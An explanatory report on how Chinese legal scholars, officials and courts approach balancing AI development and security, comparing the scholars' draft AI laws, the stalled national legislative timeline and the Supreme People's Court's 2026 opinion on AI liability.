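# What Chinese legal and policy scholars say about balancing AI development and security

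## What are Chinese scholars trying to balance, and where does the AI law stand?

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules for particular technologies and has no comprehensive national AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would prepare one, and law professors and policy researchers in China have since written complete drafts of their own. They disagree about how much such a law should restrain AI companies and how much it should help them, but they work under the same official formula, that policy should pursue development and security together (统筹发展和安全). Development here means economic and technological growth. Security is harder to define because the Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), also means safety.

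### One formula, several meanings

The State Council applied the formula to AI at a meeting on 29 June 2026. According to *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (Wei Yukun, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, the council called for faster work on key technologies, very large computing clusters and quicker commercial use of AI products. China's AI industry had more than 6,200 companies in 2025, and its core business was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan. The council also told officials to hold the "bottom line" of AI *anquan* through ethics rules, testing and certification, and graded supervision. The reported decisions do not rank one aim above the other.

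The State Council's General Office (2025) uses the word *anquan* broadly in its law-making plan. The word appears in the titles of laws and regulations on food, road traffic, computer networks and grain reserves, and in the phrase "national security". One paragraph on national security includes both an amendment to the Food Safety Law and the implementing rules of the Counter-Espionage Law. Applied to AI, *anquan* can mean that a system works reliably, that personal data stay protected, that the state is secure against foreign powers, or that politics stays stable.

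Wang Hongyu, who directs the research office of the national legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, used "security" in the national sense in a speech at a Beijing conference in July 2024. According to notes published by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Wang named "balancing development and security" as a basic principle of the future AI law and added that not developing is the greatest insecurity (不发展就是最大的不安全). He also warned that too much concern for safety could lead China to stagnate and lose its competitive advantage.

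Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, understood the formula as a balance between "safety and development". He was writing in *Forum* (Webster and Zhou), a set of responses to the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, or Model Law, which a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published in August 2023. Zhou drew attention to the articles that require human control over AI systems, including those that operate autonomously. Those articles address danger from the systems themselves, whereas Liu Taizong, a director at China's top prosecution office, was concerned with criminals. At a forum in November 2026, he warned that people who misuse deepfakes and language models threaten cybersecurity and social stability, according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026).

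Even one speaker can use *anquan* in different senses. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, said in an interview for the Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) that AI legislation must treat development and security as a unity. He then used *anquan* for a bottom line that existing laws should uphold, and a little later for the national security that China must protect while it cooperates abroad.

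Scholars who want fewer duties on companies and scholars who want more can both quote the formula accurately, so it settles very little. Wang stretches it furthest by counting growth as part of security as well as development. Xu Anbiao, a member of the legislature's Standing Committee, used neither official term when he spoke to the Global Times (2026). He described the task as balancing regulating (规范) and safeguarding (保障), though "safeguarding" can be read almost as broadly as *anquan*.

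### The rules already in force

A company that offers an AI product in China is already subject to several layers of law. Zhi told the Legal Daily that the Civil Code and the Criminal Law apply to AI as they do to everything else, and that the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law add more specific duties. Ministries and regulators have also written rules specifically for AI, which rank below these statutes.

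The rules on algorithm recommendation, in force since March 2022, govern services that select or rank what users see. The rules on deep synthesis took effect in January 2023 and cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Since 15 August 2023, separate measures have governed generative AI services offered to the public, including what they may output. Regulators also keep a registry of algorithms and review the security of certain generative AI products. Jason Zhou considered the registry and reviews strong policy tools even without a new law.

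In October 2025, lawmakers passed an amendment that added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law and took effect in January 2026. Shortly before the vote, Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, said the article would support research on theory and algorithms, promote AI infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision, according to CCTV News's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). Wang called it a provision of principle. The items he listed are tasks for the state and give companies little to comply with.

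A comprehensive law could strengthen existing duties and divide responsibility more clearly. Zhi would like the duties to file algorithms, disclose information about them and assess their safety to move from ministerial rules into higher law, which would give them more authority. Qiheng Chen, writing in Webster and Zhou's collection, observed that the generative AI measures treat both the company that builds a model and the company that sells a product based on it as "service providers". In the same collection, Mingli Shi raised the problem of overlapping regulators, using the Chinese image of nine dragons governing the water. She noted that the internet regulator, the market regulator, the industry ministry and the police ministry share authority over data protection, although the law gives the internet regulator a coordinating role.

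Local legislatures have started to fill some gaps. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run news magazine Liaowang, described local AI laws as a first step toward national rules on AI safety. Zhi likewise expects local laws and court cases to provide examples for a later national statute.

### The legislative timeline from 2023 to 2026

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) each publish a law-making plan every year. The State Council drafts many of China's bills, and the Standing Committee, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, reviews and passes most of them. A bill's place in these plans matters more than whether an official has mentioned it.

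The AI law first appeared in the State Council's 2023 legislative plan, released on 6 June of that year according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*. In the annex, the State Council (2023) listed 17 bills it intended to submit to the Standing Committee and named the ministry responsible for drafting each one. A "draft artificial intelligence law" (人工智能法草案) appeared only in a second, longer list of bills it was "preparing to submit" (预备提请), and the State Council named no ministry to draft it.

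The 2024 plan kept the draft in the preparatory category, according to Geopolitechs. Some readers read too much into this listing. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, stated that the State Council would submit the draft for review that year, but no bill followed.

In 2025 the General Office listed 16 bills for submission and a further set in preparation, but neither group still included an AI law. The only remaining mention was a call to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作), at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. The consultancy Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) concluded that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". This understates the change, since a general intention had replaced a named draft.

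The State Council used stronger wording in its 2026 plan, published on 11 May. In the preface, it promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The word "comprehensive" (综合性) was new compared with 2025. However, the plan lists no AI law among the 14 bills for submission or the 28 in preparation, so no ministry has a publicly assigned duty to draft one. An AI bill could still be added under a residual category for urgent projects that develop "new productive forces", the official term for high-technology growth, but nothing in the plan indicates that one will be.

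The legislature committed itself to less. The NPC Standing Committee's plan (2026) lists 15 bills already under review, 19 for first reading and a third group of preparatory projects, which includes legislation on the "healthy development of artificial intelligence". The bodies concerned are to continue research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review "as circumstances warrant" (视情). Its plan from a year earlier (2025) used the same words and put AI in the same group. The main difference is that the neighbouring item now covers online abuse instead of online lawbreaking in general.

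Officials talked about the law more often as 2026 went on, and not always in the same terms:

- On 27 May Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, promised to speed up "research and advancement" of comprehensive AI legislation, as Ji Chenghai (2026), in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, reported. "Research" makes this slightly weaker than the State Council's own sentence.
- On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's planning ministry, brought back the title that had vanished from the plans. According to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), it undertook to speed up the legislative process for the "Artificial Intelligence Law".
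- On 23 October the central commission for cybersecurity and informatization issued its plan for 2026 to 2030. Cheng Liang (2026), in *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发*, reported that it puts AI first in a list of fields that need "foundational legislation" (基础性立法).

The fullest statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) quoted him as promising faster work on "foundational, comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法), a phrase that combines two adjectives earlier statements had used separately. The legislation would supply the "four beams and eight pillars" of the legal system for AI, a stock phrase for the main frame of a building. Wang also promised quicker legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life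 of an AI system. Under this plan, a comprehensive law would leave many details to other rules. Caixin's report gives no date for a bill and notes that China still has no unified national statute on AI.

A day later, Liu Taizong told the forum in Zhejiang that prosecutors would work with legislative and administrative bodies on legal frameworks "such as the AI law", in China Daily's translation. The government had not published a draft by early December 2026. Its language about the law has become firmer since 2025, but the bill's place in the legislature's calendar has not changed.

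### How scholars' drafts reach lawmakers

Without an official text, the scholars' drafts are the most detailed picture of what a Chinese AI law could contain. They have no legal force, and lawmakers don't have to respond to them. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the Model Law is labeled "unofficial scholars' draft", and its title page identifies the text as the product of a CASS research project. CASS is a state academy, so its researchers are closer to government than a foreign reader might infer from the word "unofficial". Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office for cyber and information law when the draft appeared, led the team.

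University law schools are the other main source. Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) reported that seven of them, with support from other universities, issued a draft on 16 March 2024 for the public and lawmakers to consider. This was the Artificial Intelligence Law (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars), or Scholars' Draft. Its best-known author is Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. A draft from Zhejiang University followed in October 2026.

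Scholars also advise officials without drafting bills. Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University who has chaired the national expert committee on AI governance, argues for "agile governance", in which the state works with companies, issues partial rules quickly and revises them often. Academics also meet officials directly at conferences. Wang Hongyu gave his 2024 speech at an annual meeting on internet law that brings together lawmakers, ministries, companies and universities. NPC delegates can propose bills too, though with little effect so far. Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* counts 268 bills from delegates in 2025 and places the AI law among the recurring proposals on which committee reports offered no meaningful news.

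In both its 2025 and 2026 plans, the legislature's Standing Committee promised closer contact with the China Law Society (the official association of legal scholars), state think tanks and research institutes. The 2026 plan adds that their research should be put to practical use. Scholarly bodies sometimes receive a formal drafting role. The State Council's 2026 plan, for example, names the China Law Society and the Ministry of Justice as joint drafters of regulations on supply chain security. Public consultation normally comes later, once an official draft exists. The Communist Party has authority over this whole process, and the Standing Committee's 2026 plan requires lawmakers to report major legislative matters and major drafting problems to the Party's central leadership for instructions.

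Some scholars' drafts have fed directly into legislative work in China and left a recognisable mark on the official version, but the Personal Information Protection Law, an example in Webster and Zhou's collection, suggests that delay can make a draft less useful. A government office asked a team to work on the subject, and the team, as the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua later recounted, produced a draft in 2005. The official effort then stalled for years. By the time lawmakers returned to it in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the draft no longer fitted, and little of it is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. In the explanation that accompanied the Model Law, Zhou Hui's team offered the text as a reference for lawmakers and announced a version 2.0, which appeared in April 2024.

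## How do the scholars' draft laws divide promotion from control?

The scholars' drafts all offer AI companies support and impose duties on them. The support is much the same in each: computing power, public data, research money and trained staff. The drafts differ on the duties, most of all on whether a company must ask permission before it starts work.

### The Model Law: permits on the list, filing off it

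*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), available from DigiChina in Chinese and English, puts promotion in Articles 15 to 22. The state is to supply public computing power, open up data, fund core areas of AI and encourage government bodies to try out AI products. These articles mostly use words like "support" and "encourage", so a company could claim little under them in court.

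To control AI, a single regulator, the National AI Office (Article 12), would draw up a negative list of products and services. Under Article 23, it would consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, or obtained or used it illegally. The harm test doesn't mention mistakes made by the system itself.

A company with a product on the list needs a permit before it develops the product, and not only before it sells it (Article 24). The procedure runs as follows:

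- The applicant must be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs specialist staff, systems for quality control, data security and ethics review, technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and adequate premises and funding (Article 25).
- The regulator makes a first check of the papers within 10 working days. It must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, and can take 10 more (Article 27).
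- The permit covers a fixed period and scope. The company must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk (Article 29).
- While the system runs on its own, humans must be able to step in or take over at any time (Article 50).

For software that changes every few weeks, having to reapply could be a bigger burden than the wait for the first permit. A company that operates without a permit faces a fine of up to 4% of its previous year's revenue.

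A company whose AI is not on the list can launch first and file afterwards. It then has 10 working days to send the regulator its contact details, the type of algorithm, the area of use and its own safety assessment (Article 44). Only providers must file, so a laboratory that only researches unlisted AI does not have to. Version 1.0 sets no minimum number of users, so a two-person company with fifty customers must file just as a large platform does. Providers must also test their systems before release, keep risk records for three years and carry out an audit at least every two years.

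Developers of foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, have extra duties whether or not the list covers them. Article 43 requires them to set up a supervisory body of mainly outsiders and publish an annual social responsibility report.

The draft softens enforcement. The regulator would publish a list of minor offences that carry no penalty (Article 55) and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with reduced liability (Article 56). Companies whose compliance systems pass an evaluation could avoid administrative penalties, and prosecutors could decide not to charge them (Article 69).

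### Objections to the list, and the later versions

The balance between promotion and control depends almost entirely on how long the negative list is, and Zhou Hui's team did not write one. This was the main objection in Webster and Zhou's DigiChina collection, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold the technology back. Jason Zhou added that the draft does not make clear how the list would relate to the Ministry of Science and Technology's ethics reviews.

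The proposed regulator drew criticism too. Shi argued that a new office would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and that lawmakers would have to limit the agencies already active in the field. Qiheng Chen thought lawmakers must first establish which AI harms existing law cannot address. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, expected companies to face overlapping filings and security assessments under AI law and data law. Chen also objected that version 1.0 treats open-source models like any others, although researchers who release them may lack the money for continuous compliance.

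Zhou Hui's team defended its approach in the explanation that accompanied the draft. In Jason Zhou's summary, the list is meant to balance safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line. Wang Jun, another of the drafters, argued that distrust among consumers limits the industry's growth and that "clear and specified obligations" improve the business environment. That is a reasonable reply to the view that duties are bad for business as such, but it does little to answer Shi's complaint that companies can't yet tell what the obligations are.

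The team kept the negative list in later versions and added incentives. Version 1.1 followed in September 2023 and version 2.0 on 16 April 2024. The drafters of 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Version 2.0 has provisions on open source and intellectual property, according to the summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024). It also introduced an expert committee on AI ethics, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for investment in AI safety, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. Under version 1.0, a company that spent more on safety benefited mainly if it later broke the law, because a sound compliance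 system could reduce or cancel the penalty. The tax benefit rewards the same spending even if the company never breaks the law, so one measure serves both promotion and control.

Version 3.0 appeared in June 2025. It keeps a system of permits and registration based on the negative list, according to the summary by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. It adds a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, particularly where the cause of harm is uncertain or many parties contributed to it. Small and medium-sized companies get tax incentives, outside evaluation services and support for open source. The new version also protects whistleblowers, gives end users their own rights, and requires an assessment of whether new and existing rules still suit the technology and its dangers.

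These changes address Chen's point about open source more directly than Shi's point about the list. A company still can't know whether it needs a permit until the regulator publishes the list.

### The Scholars' Draft: start first, extra duties later

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, the Scholars' Draft, did without a negative list. Under Article 49 a company needs a licence only where some other law or administrative regulation demands one. The draft concentrates control on "critical AI", and Article 50 gives three main routes into that category:

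- AI used in critical information infrastructure, meaning the computer systems behind essential services
- AI with a significant effect on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- Foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use

Other laws and regulations can add cases. The draft gives no figure for the foundation-model threshold, so a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will cross it. Regulators identify critical AI and notify the provider, which then has seven working days to register (Articles 53 and 62).

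Articles 51 to 57 require the company to create a security unit, publish the contact details of the person responsible, and assess risks at least once a year. The company must also disclose the risks it finds, give users practical means of supervising the system, have an emergency plan, and report a merger, a division or its own closure.

Developers and providers have duties even when their AI is outside the critical category. They must assess their products before launch for discrimination and for risks to the public and individuals (Article 42), and report major security incidents (Article 43). Providers must also put machine-readable marks on the content their systems produce (Article 48).

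A separate chapter, Articles 32 to 40, gives individuals rights. People whose interests an AI system may significantly affect can ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have it remade with human participation. Employers may not dismiss or punish workers based on AI alone. If a provider refuses a request or delays too long, the person can sue. Version 1.0 of the Model Law offered users an explanation and a right to complain if it was unreasonable, but no human review.

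The Scholars' Draft also gives developers more. Article 24 would let them train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the purpose differs from the original one and the use does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Developers would have to state the source clearly. Authors and publishers would bear the cost of this, whereas the state would pay for most of the other promotion measures.

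Article 95 exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI from the whole law. This fits poorly with the other articles, because a free, open-source model could be large enough to count as critical AI under Article 50, yet Article 95 would release its developer from every duty in the law. Article 90 also protects developers of open-source foundation models from joint liability for what others do with them, but this matters only for models that aren't free, since Article 95 already exempts the rest.

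Companies that run an effective compliance system, cooperate with investigators and accept their penalties can have those administrative or criminal penalties reduced or cancelled (Article 93). People harmed by the product can still claim compensation.

### A hospital triage tool under both drafts

Suppose a small Chinese company downloads a free open model, trains it further on hospital records, and sells hospitals a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency.

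Under version 1.0 of the Model Law, the company must first check the negative list. If the list includes medical triage, the company needs a permit before it begins the further training, and must show that it has specialists for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance. A small company might give up at that point. If triage isn't on the list, the company can start selling and has 10 working days to file. The hospital needs neither a permit nor a filing because it only uses the tool. The organisation that released the original model may also have to file and meet the duties for foundation models, because Article 71 counts anyone who offers AI to the public as a provider, whether or not they charge.

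Under the Scholars' Draft, the company needs no AI permit, but Article 72 requires anyone who uses AI for medical services to hold the licences that other laws prescribe. Triage affects patients' lives, so regulators would probably designate the tool as critical AI. The company would then have to register and meet the requirements for annual assessments, a security unit and an emergency plan. Small companies are not exempt from these duties. The hospital may use the ranking only as a reference, so its staff still make the decision. The draft exempts the original model because it is free and open, but it covers the company's own tool, which is neither.

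Suppose the tool ranks a patient with a heart attack as a minor case, and the patient dies. Under Article 66 of version 1.0, the company must pay compensation if it failed in its duties under the law, unless it can prove it was not at fault. The same rule applies to the developer of the original model. Article 66 doesn't cover the hospital, whose liability would depend on other law.

Article 85 of the Scholars' Draft likewise requires the provider of a critical AI product to prove that it was not at fault. Article 86 makes the hospital liable if its staff were at fault, for instance because they followed the ranking without looking at the patient. The family could also claim against the producer and seller for a defective product, and seek punitive damages if the company knew of a serious danger and did nothing.

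Chinese courts already have their own guidance on AI disputes, in an opinion the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, explained that it makes companies liable only if they are at fault. Chen (2026) reported in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* that Shen also said free open-source AI can be exempt, because its providers charge nothing and cannot control what others later do with it. On Shen's account, the developer of the original model faces less legal risk today than it would under version 1.0.

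### Is the Model Law really the stricter draft?

Wang and colleagues call the Model Law "centralized" and "precautionary", and the Scholars' Draft flexible and tiered. The list of 30 people credited with version 3.0 of the Model Law includes names matching all five authors, so they probably worked on it themselves. Their comparison is still unflattering to the Model Law, because they present the Scholars' Draft as a move away from "rigid regulation".

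The Model Law centralizes supervision in one national AI authority, with local offices below it. The Scholars' Draft leaves supervision to existing departments, each in its own field, with a mechanism to coordinate them (Articles 58 to 60). This avoids a dispute over a new authority's powers but keeps the overlaps between departments that a single authority was meant to end.

"Precautionary" fits only the Model Law's rules for listed AI, which needs a permit before development. Unlisted AI can reach the market without approval. If triage AI stayed off the list, the small company would face lighter requirements under version 1.0 of the Model Law, with a filing and an audit every two years, than under the Scholars' Draft as a provider of critical AI.

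The Scholars' Draft is flexible mainly in letting companies start. The duties in Articles 41 to 48 apply to everyone from the beginning, although Wang and colleagues write that the draft imposes compliance obligations only after regulators designate an AI system as critical. In serious cases, fines can reach 5% of turnover, compared with 4% in version 1.0, and regulators can bar the managers responsible from senior posts for a time. The draft is more lenient on liability for systems not designated as critical, where the company doesn't have to prove its innocence.

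The two drafts differ on when control should begin and who should exercise it, and much less on how heavy it should be. The drafters were not rival camps, as Zhou Hui and six of the Scholars' Draft's seven drafters wrote together in a roundtable for a Beihang University journal (Yang, Zhang and colleagues 2024, *人工智能法*). The roundtable opens with a heading that gives security and development equal weight.

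### Zhejiang University's draft

Zhejiang University launched its own expert draft of an AI law on 24 September 2026, and the national press took it up in October. The team held talks with ministries, visited more than 20 companies and cut the text from 174 articles to 99, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Sun Xiaoxia, who directs the university's institute for digital law, argued in the same article that danger comes from a poor match between a system's abilities, the reliability of its judgement and the task people give it, rather than from how powerful the machine is.

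The draft grades capability, "cognitive maturity" and task impact separately. Capability has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. Cognitive maturity, which includes accuracy, recognition of unusual inputs and human takeover, also has four. Task impact has three, and the draft presumes a high impact wherever life and health are at stake. This gives 48 possible combinations. An assessment applies to one version of a system in one use and setting. Some applications are forbidden whatever their grade.

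The triage tool would therefore count as high-impact from the start. If it only advised a nurse, its capability level would be low, and it would presumably need less maturity than a tool that rearranged the queue by itself. Sun would move a system that performed badly to simpler work rather than scrap it. Neither a negative list nor the category of critical AI makes that distinction easily, because each either includes a system or excludes it.

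Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. Sun describes the match between system and task as a common basis for supervision, market entry and liability, which might reduce duplication because a company could in principle use one assessment for all three.

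It is harder to judge whether small firms would gain. Sun still wants graded conditions for entering the market, and he wants companies to repeat the assessment when the system or its task changes. A firm that updates its system often could have more paperwork than under version 1.0 of the Model Law, which requires only an amended filing when an unlisted product's registered details change. Sun acknowledges that the team has not yet decided how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, or how the result would affect liability in court.

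## Why do many scholars put development first, and who disagrees?

Many Chinese legal scholars argue that an AI law should above all help the industry grow. Sun Xiaoxia's refusal to treat powerful AI as dangerous in itself is part of this wider argument, which supporters often sum up as "not developing is the greatest insecurity". Hardly any of them want a law without duties. Scholars disagree about how heavy the duties should be, who should pay when AI does harm, and whether China needs a comprehensive law yet.

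### From a meeting with German business to an argument about AI law

Zhang Linghan applied the sentence to AI in the Beihang University roundtable by Yang and colleagues, two months before the legislative official Wang Hongyu did so in July 2024. She cites a People's Daily report of 20 June 2023 on Premier Li Qiang's talk with German business representatives, so she took a remark from economic diplomacy and applied it to domestic regulation.

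Zhang sees China as a "leading catcher-up" (领先的追赶者) in fierce international competition, behind the United States. She reasons that a country in that position loses security if it falls further behind, and concludes that the law should lighten companies' duties, leave room for mistakes and exempt some conduct from liability. The premise that China is catching up may be losing acceptance. In July 2026 the interviewer for the Legal Daily called China a leading country in AI technology and applications, and didn't mention catching up.

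Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, gave the most concrete evidence in the roundtable. Cheng cited surveys showing that Chinese developers train large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. The Chinese data they can get comes mainly from local government portals and major news sites, because copyright largely prevents them from using commercial data and CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers. Cheng also reported that small companies know little about the rules that apply to them. Cheng thought that giving every company the same duties could favor large firms, and proposed simpler filing, fewer items to register and cheaper testing for small ones.

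Cheng doesn't say how many companies the surveys covered, so it is hard to know how widely the findings apply. The findings also support a narrower claim than the slogan. A shortage of Chinese text is a reason to change copyright law, and confusion among small firms is a reason to simplify the rules for them, but neither is a reason to reduce a large company's safety duties. Zhou Hui's team had already moved closer to Cheng's position on small firms in version 2.0 of the Model Law, which requires filing only from providers with a certain number of users.

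Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University went further than Cheng. They called innovation the first goal of AI legislation and complained that scholars often overlook it because they are used to thinking in terms of risk prevention. They argued that AI's dangers had become stable and easy to classify, and that even newer products such as Sora and Claude had not had effects far beyond what lawmakers imagined. They therefore wanted the law to rely mainly on market incentives, with the state stepping in where markets fail, for example when early entrants keep later ones away from shared resources. They still wanted safety standards and ethics reviews.

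That was in May 2024, and the claim that the dangers are stable has not held up well. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the expansion of its models because of increased risk, according to the Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026).

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) instead compared China with Europe. In *人工智能立法*, they pointed out that the European Union mostly buys its AI from foreign companies, so its lawmakers think more about defence than about winning a technological race. China has its own AI industry, which it could lose. They warned against "pan-securitization" (泛安全化), which means treating more and more matters as security problems until companies can hardly experiment. They would put promoting the industry first, while keeping minimum protections for core social values, ethical principles and national security.

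The floor that Xu and Zhang Limei set, "national security" and "core social values", is broad. It could justify many of the controls they want to avoid, and they don't explain who would keep the two terms narrow. They also claim that China's internal market is too small, compared with the EU's, to make strict rules effective against giant foreign companies. This is surprising, given China's population of 1.4 billion, and they offer no figures to support it.

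Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法*, argued more generally that "risk anxiety" should not lead China's legislation. He said that people who fear AI imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, although several dangers are less likely to occur together than any one of them is alone. He is right about the probability, but it doesn't help his case much, because lawmakers have to prepare for any of these harms, and the chance that at least one occurs is no lower than the chance of the most likely one.

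Yang Jianjun, a professor at the Northwest University of Political Science and Law, put security first in the roundtable. He wrote that security is the precondition and foundation of AI's long-term development, so the law should first prevent attacks, interference, illegal use and accidents, and promote the industry on that condition. He would require developers of critical AI to plan, build and operate safety measures together with the system itself. He also wanted the law to stop AI from giving people social scores or monitoring their emotions at work and in education.

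Yang still has views in common with Zhang Linghan. He thinks progress in AI strengthens national security, for instance through disaster warning and counter-terrorism, and he too warns that harsh controls could stifle the technology. They worked on the same Scholars' Draft and could agree on a list of duties, whichever goal each put first.

Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2024 when she taught at the University of Hong Kong, argues that lenient regulation is itself dangerous, which would mean that putting development first creates security risks of its own. The Chinese government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict with them. In her view, its rules protect the public very little and mainly signal support for growth. This may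 give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over foreign competitors, but regulators could fall behind the technology, leading to accidents or even disasters.

### What the Supreme People's Court decided

Judges have to apply the balance between development and security to particular cases, and in each case somebody has to bear the loss. On 7 September 2026 China's highest court issued a 24-article opinion on disputes involving AI, which commits judges to giving development and security equal weight (Supreme People's Court, 2026). Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, describes the opinion, which isn't legislation, as a judicial policy document that tells courts how to apply existing law and carries considerable practical authority.

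Under Article 3, a person harmed by AI must generally show that the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges assess fault by looking at how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it carried, what precautions were technically possible and which ones the company took. According to Zhao, the court explained that heavy liability while the industry is at an early stage could discourage innovation.

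This is the development-first argument, but the court had less freedom than the explanation implies. Under the Civil Code, liability without fault and a presumption of fault both require a specific legal provision, so judges could not have introduced either for AI in general, though a future AI law could. Both scholars wanted to promote the industry, but their drafts would make some companies prove they were not at fault. Those companies are better off under the court's default rule.

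Self-driving cars and other physical AI products are an exception to the default fault principle. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that they fall under product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. Providers of medical and financial AI owe a higher duty of care, but the fault principle still applies to them. If judges treated the hospital triage tool as a service and not as a physical product, the dead patient's family would have to prove that the company had been careless. But if the company held the relevant records and refused to produce them without good reason, the court could presume that the family's claim was true.

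For generative AI, the court adapted the rule that already protects internet platforms. If a chatbot produces defamatory text, for example, the provider becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. Sun Haoliang notes that the victim doesn't need to supply a web address, because the text may exist only in a chatbot's answer. The provider may have to stop generating the content or block the instructions that lead to it.

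Some of the court's senior judges worried about being too generous to AI companies. Jiang Peishan (2026) reported in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* that when the court's adjudication committee met to examine the draft, it insisted that companies "cannot only profit and not bear responsibility" (企业不能只获利不担责) and wanted judges to restrain developers' drive for profit. A provider that ignores an obvious infringement could be liable even if nobody has notified it. The opinion has no separate article on this, so the committee relied on an existing provision of the Civil Code.

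Pan Jingui, a law professor at the Southwest University of Political Science and Law, rejects the comparison with internet platforms. He told the Procuratorate Daily in October that the old defence of "technological neutrality" assumed a provider had no real control over how people used its technology. Developers of generative AI choose the training data, design the model and filter its output, so they take part in producing the content. The court's drafting team had reached nearly the opposite view, that harm from generative AI closely resembles older kinds of online infringement. Pan's description of the technology is more convincing, though controlling the training doesn't mean a developer could have foreseen a particular false sentence about a particular person.

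In the same article, Li Shiliang, president of the Sichuan Lawyers Association and a delegate to the national legislature, called for curbing current abuses by imposing heavier legal liability on those who develop and control AI. Neither he nor Pan proposed a specific rule there. They could mean a presumption of fault, larger damages or stricter enforcement, and these would affect companies very differently.

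Open-source developers received special treatment, but less than headlines about an exemption suggest. Han Xuzhi had argued in the roundtable that people who give software away can hardly control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage the open-source community. Shen Weixing praised the court's approach for much the same reason. The article, which You Yunting (2026) quotes in full in *最高院出台新规*, covers only people who release, free of charge, "some of the code modules" needed to develop AI software and publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks. If someone else then uses a module to cause harm, a court "may" find the developer not liable.

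A complete trained model doesn't clearly count as a code module, but its developer can still ask for "appropriate" relief under a more general clause, under which judges must weigh the licence, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. The practising lawyer You checked the licences of several leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. He found only standard disclaimers, with no account of functions or risks, and doubted that they would be enough. However, the article doesn't require the explanation to be in the licence, so developers might be able to rely on documents published elsewhere.

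The development side won only part of what Cheng had asked for on training data. Companies may generally train models on personal information that is already public, within reasonable limits and unless the person has refused. If training significantly affects someone's rights, companies need consent as the law requires. Opinions were too divided for the court to decide whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful.

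Shen told CCTV News that the main dispute during drafting was whether rules would obstruct technology and industry. He answered with the slogan and called rules the seat belt that lets the industry go fast. Fang Jianzhong (2026) used the same image in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, but thought the test for fault and the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models were still hard to apply.

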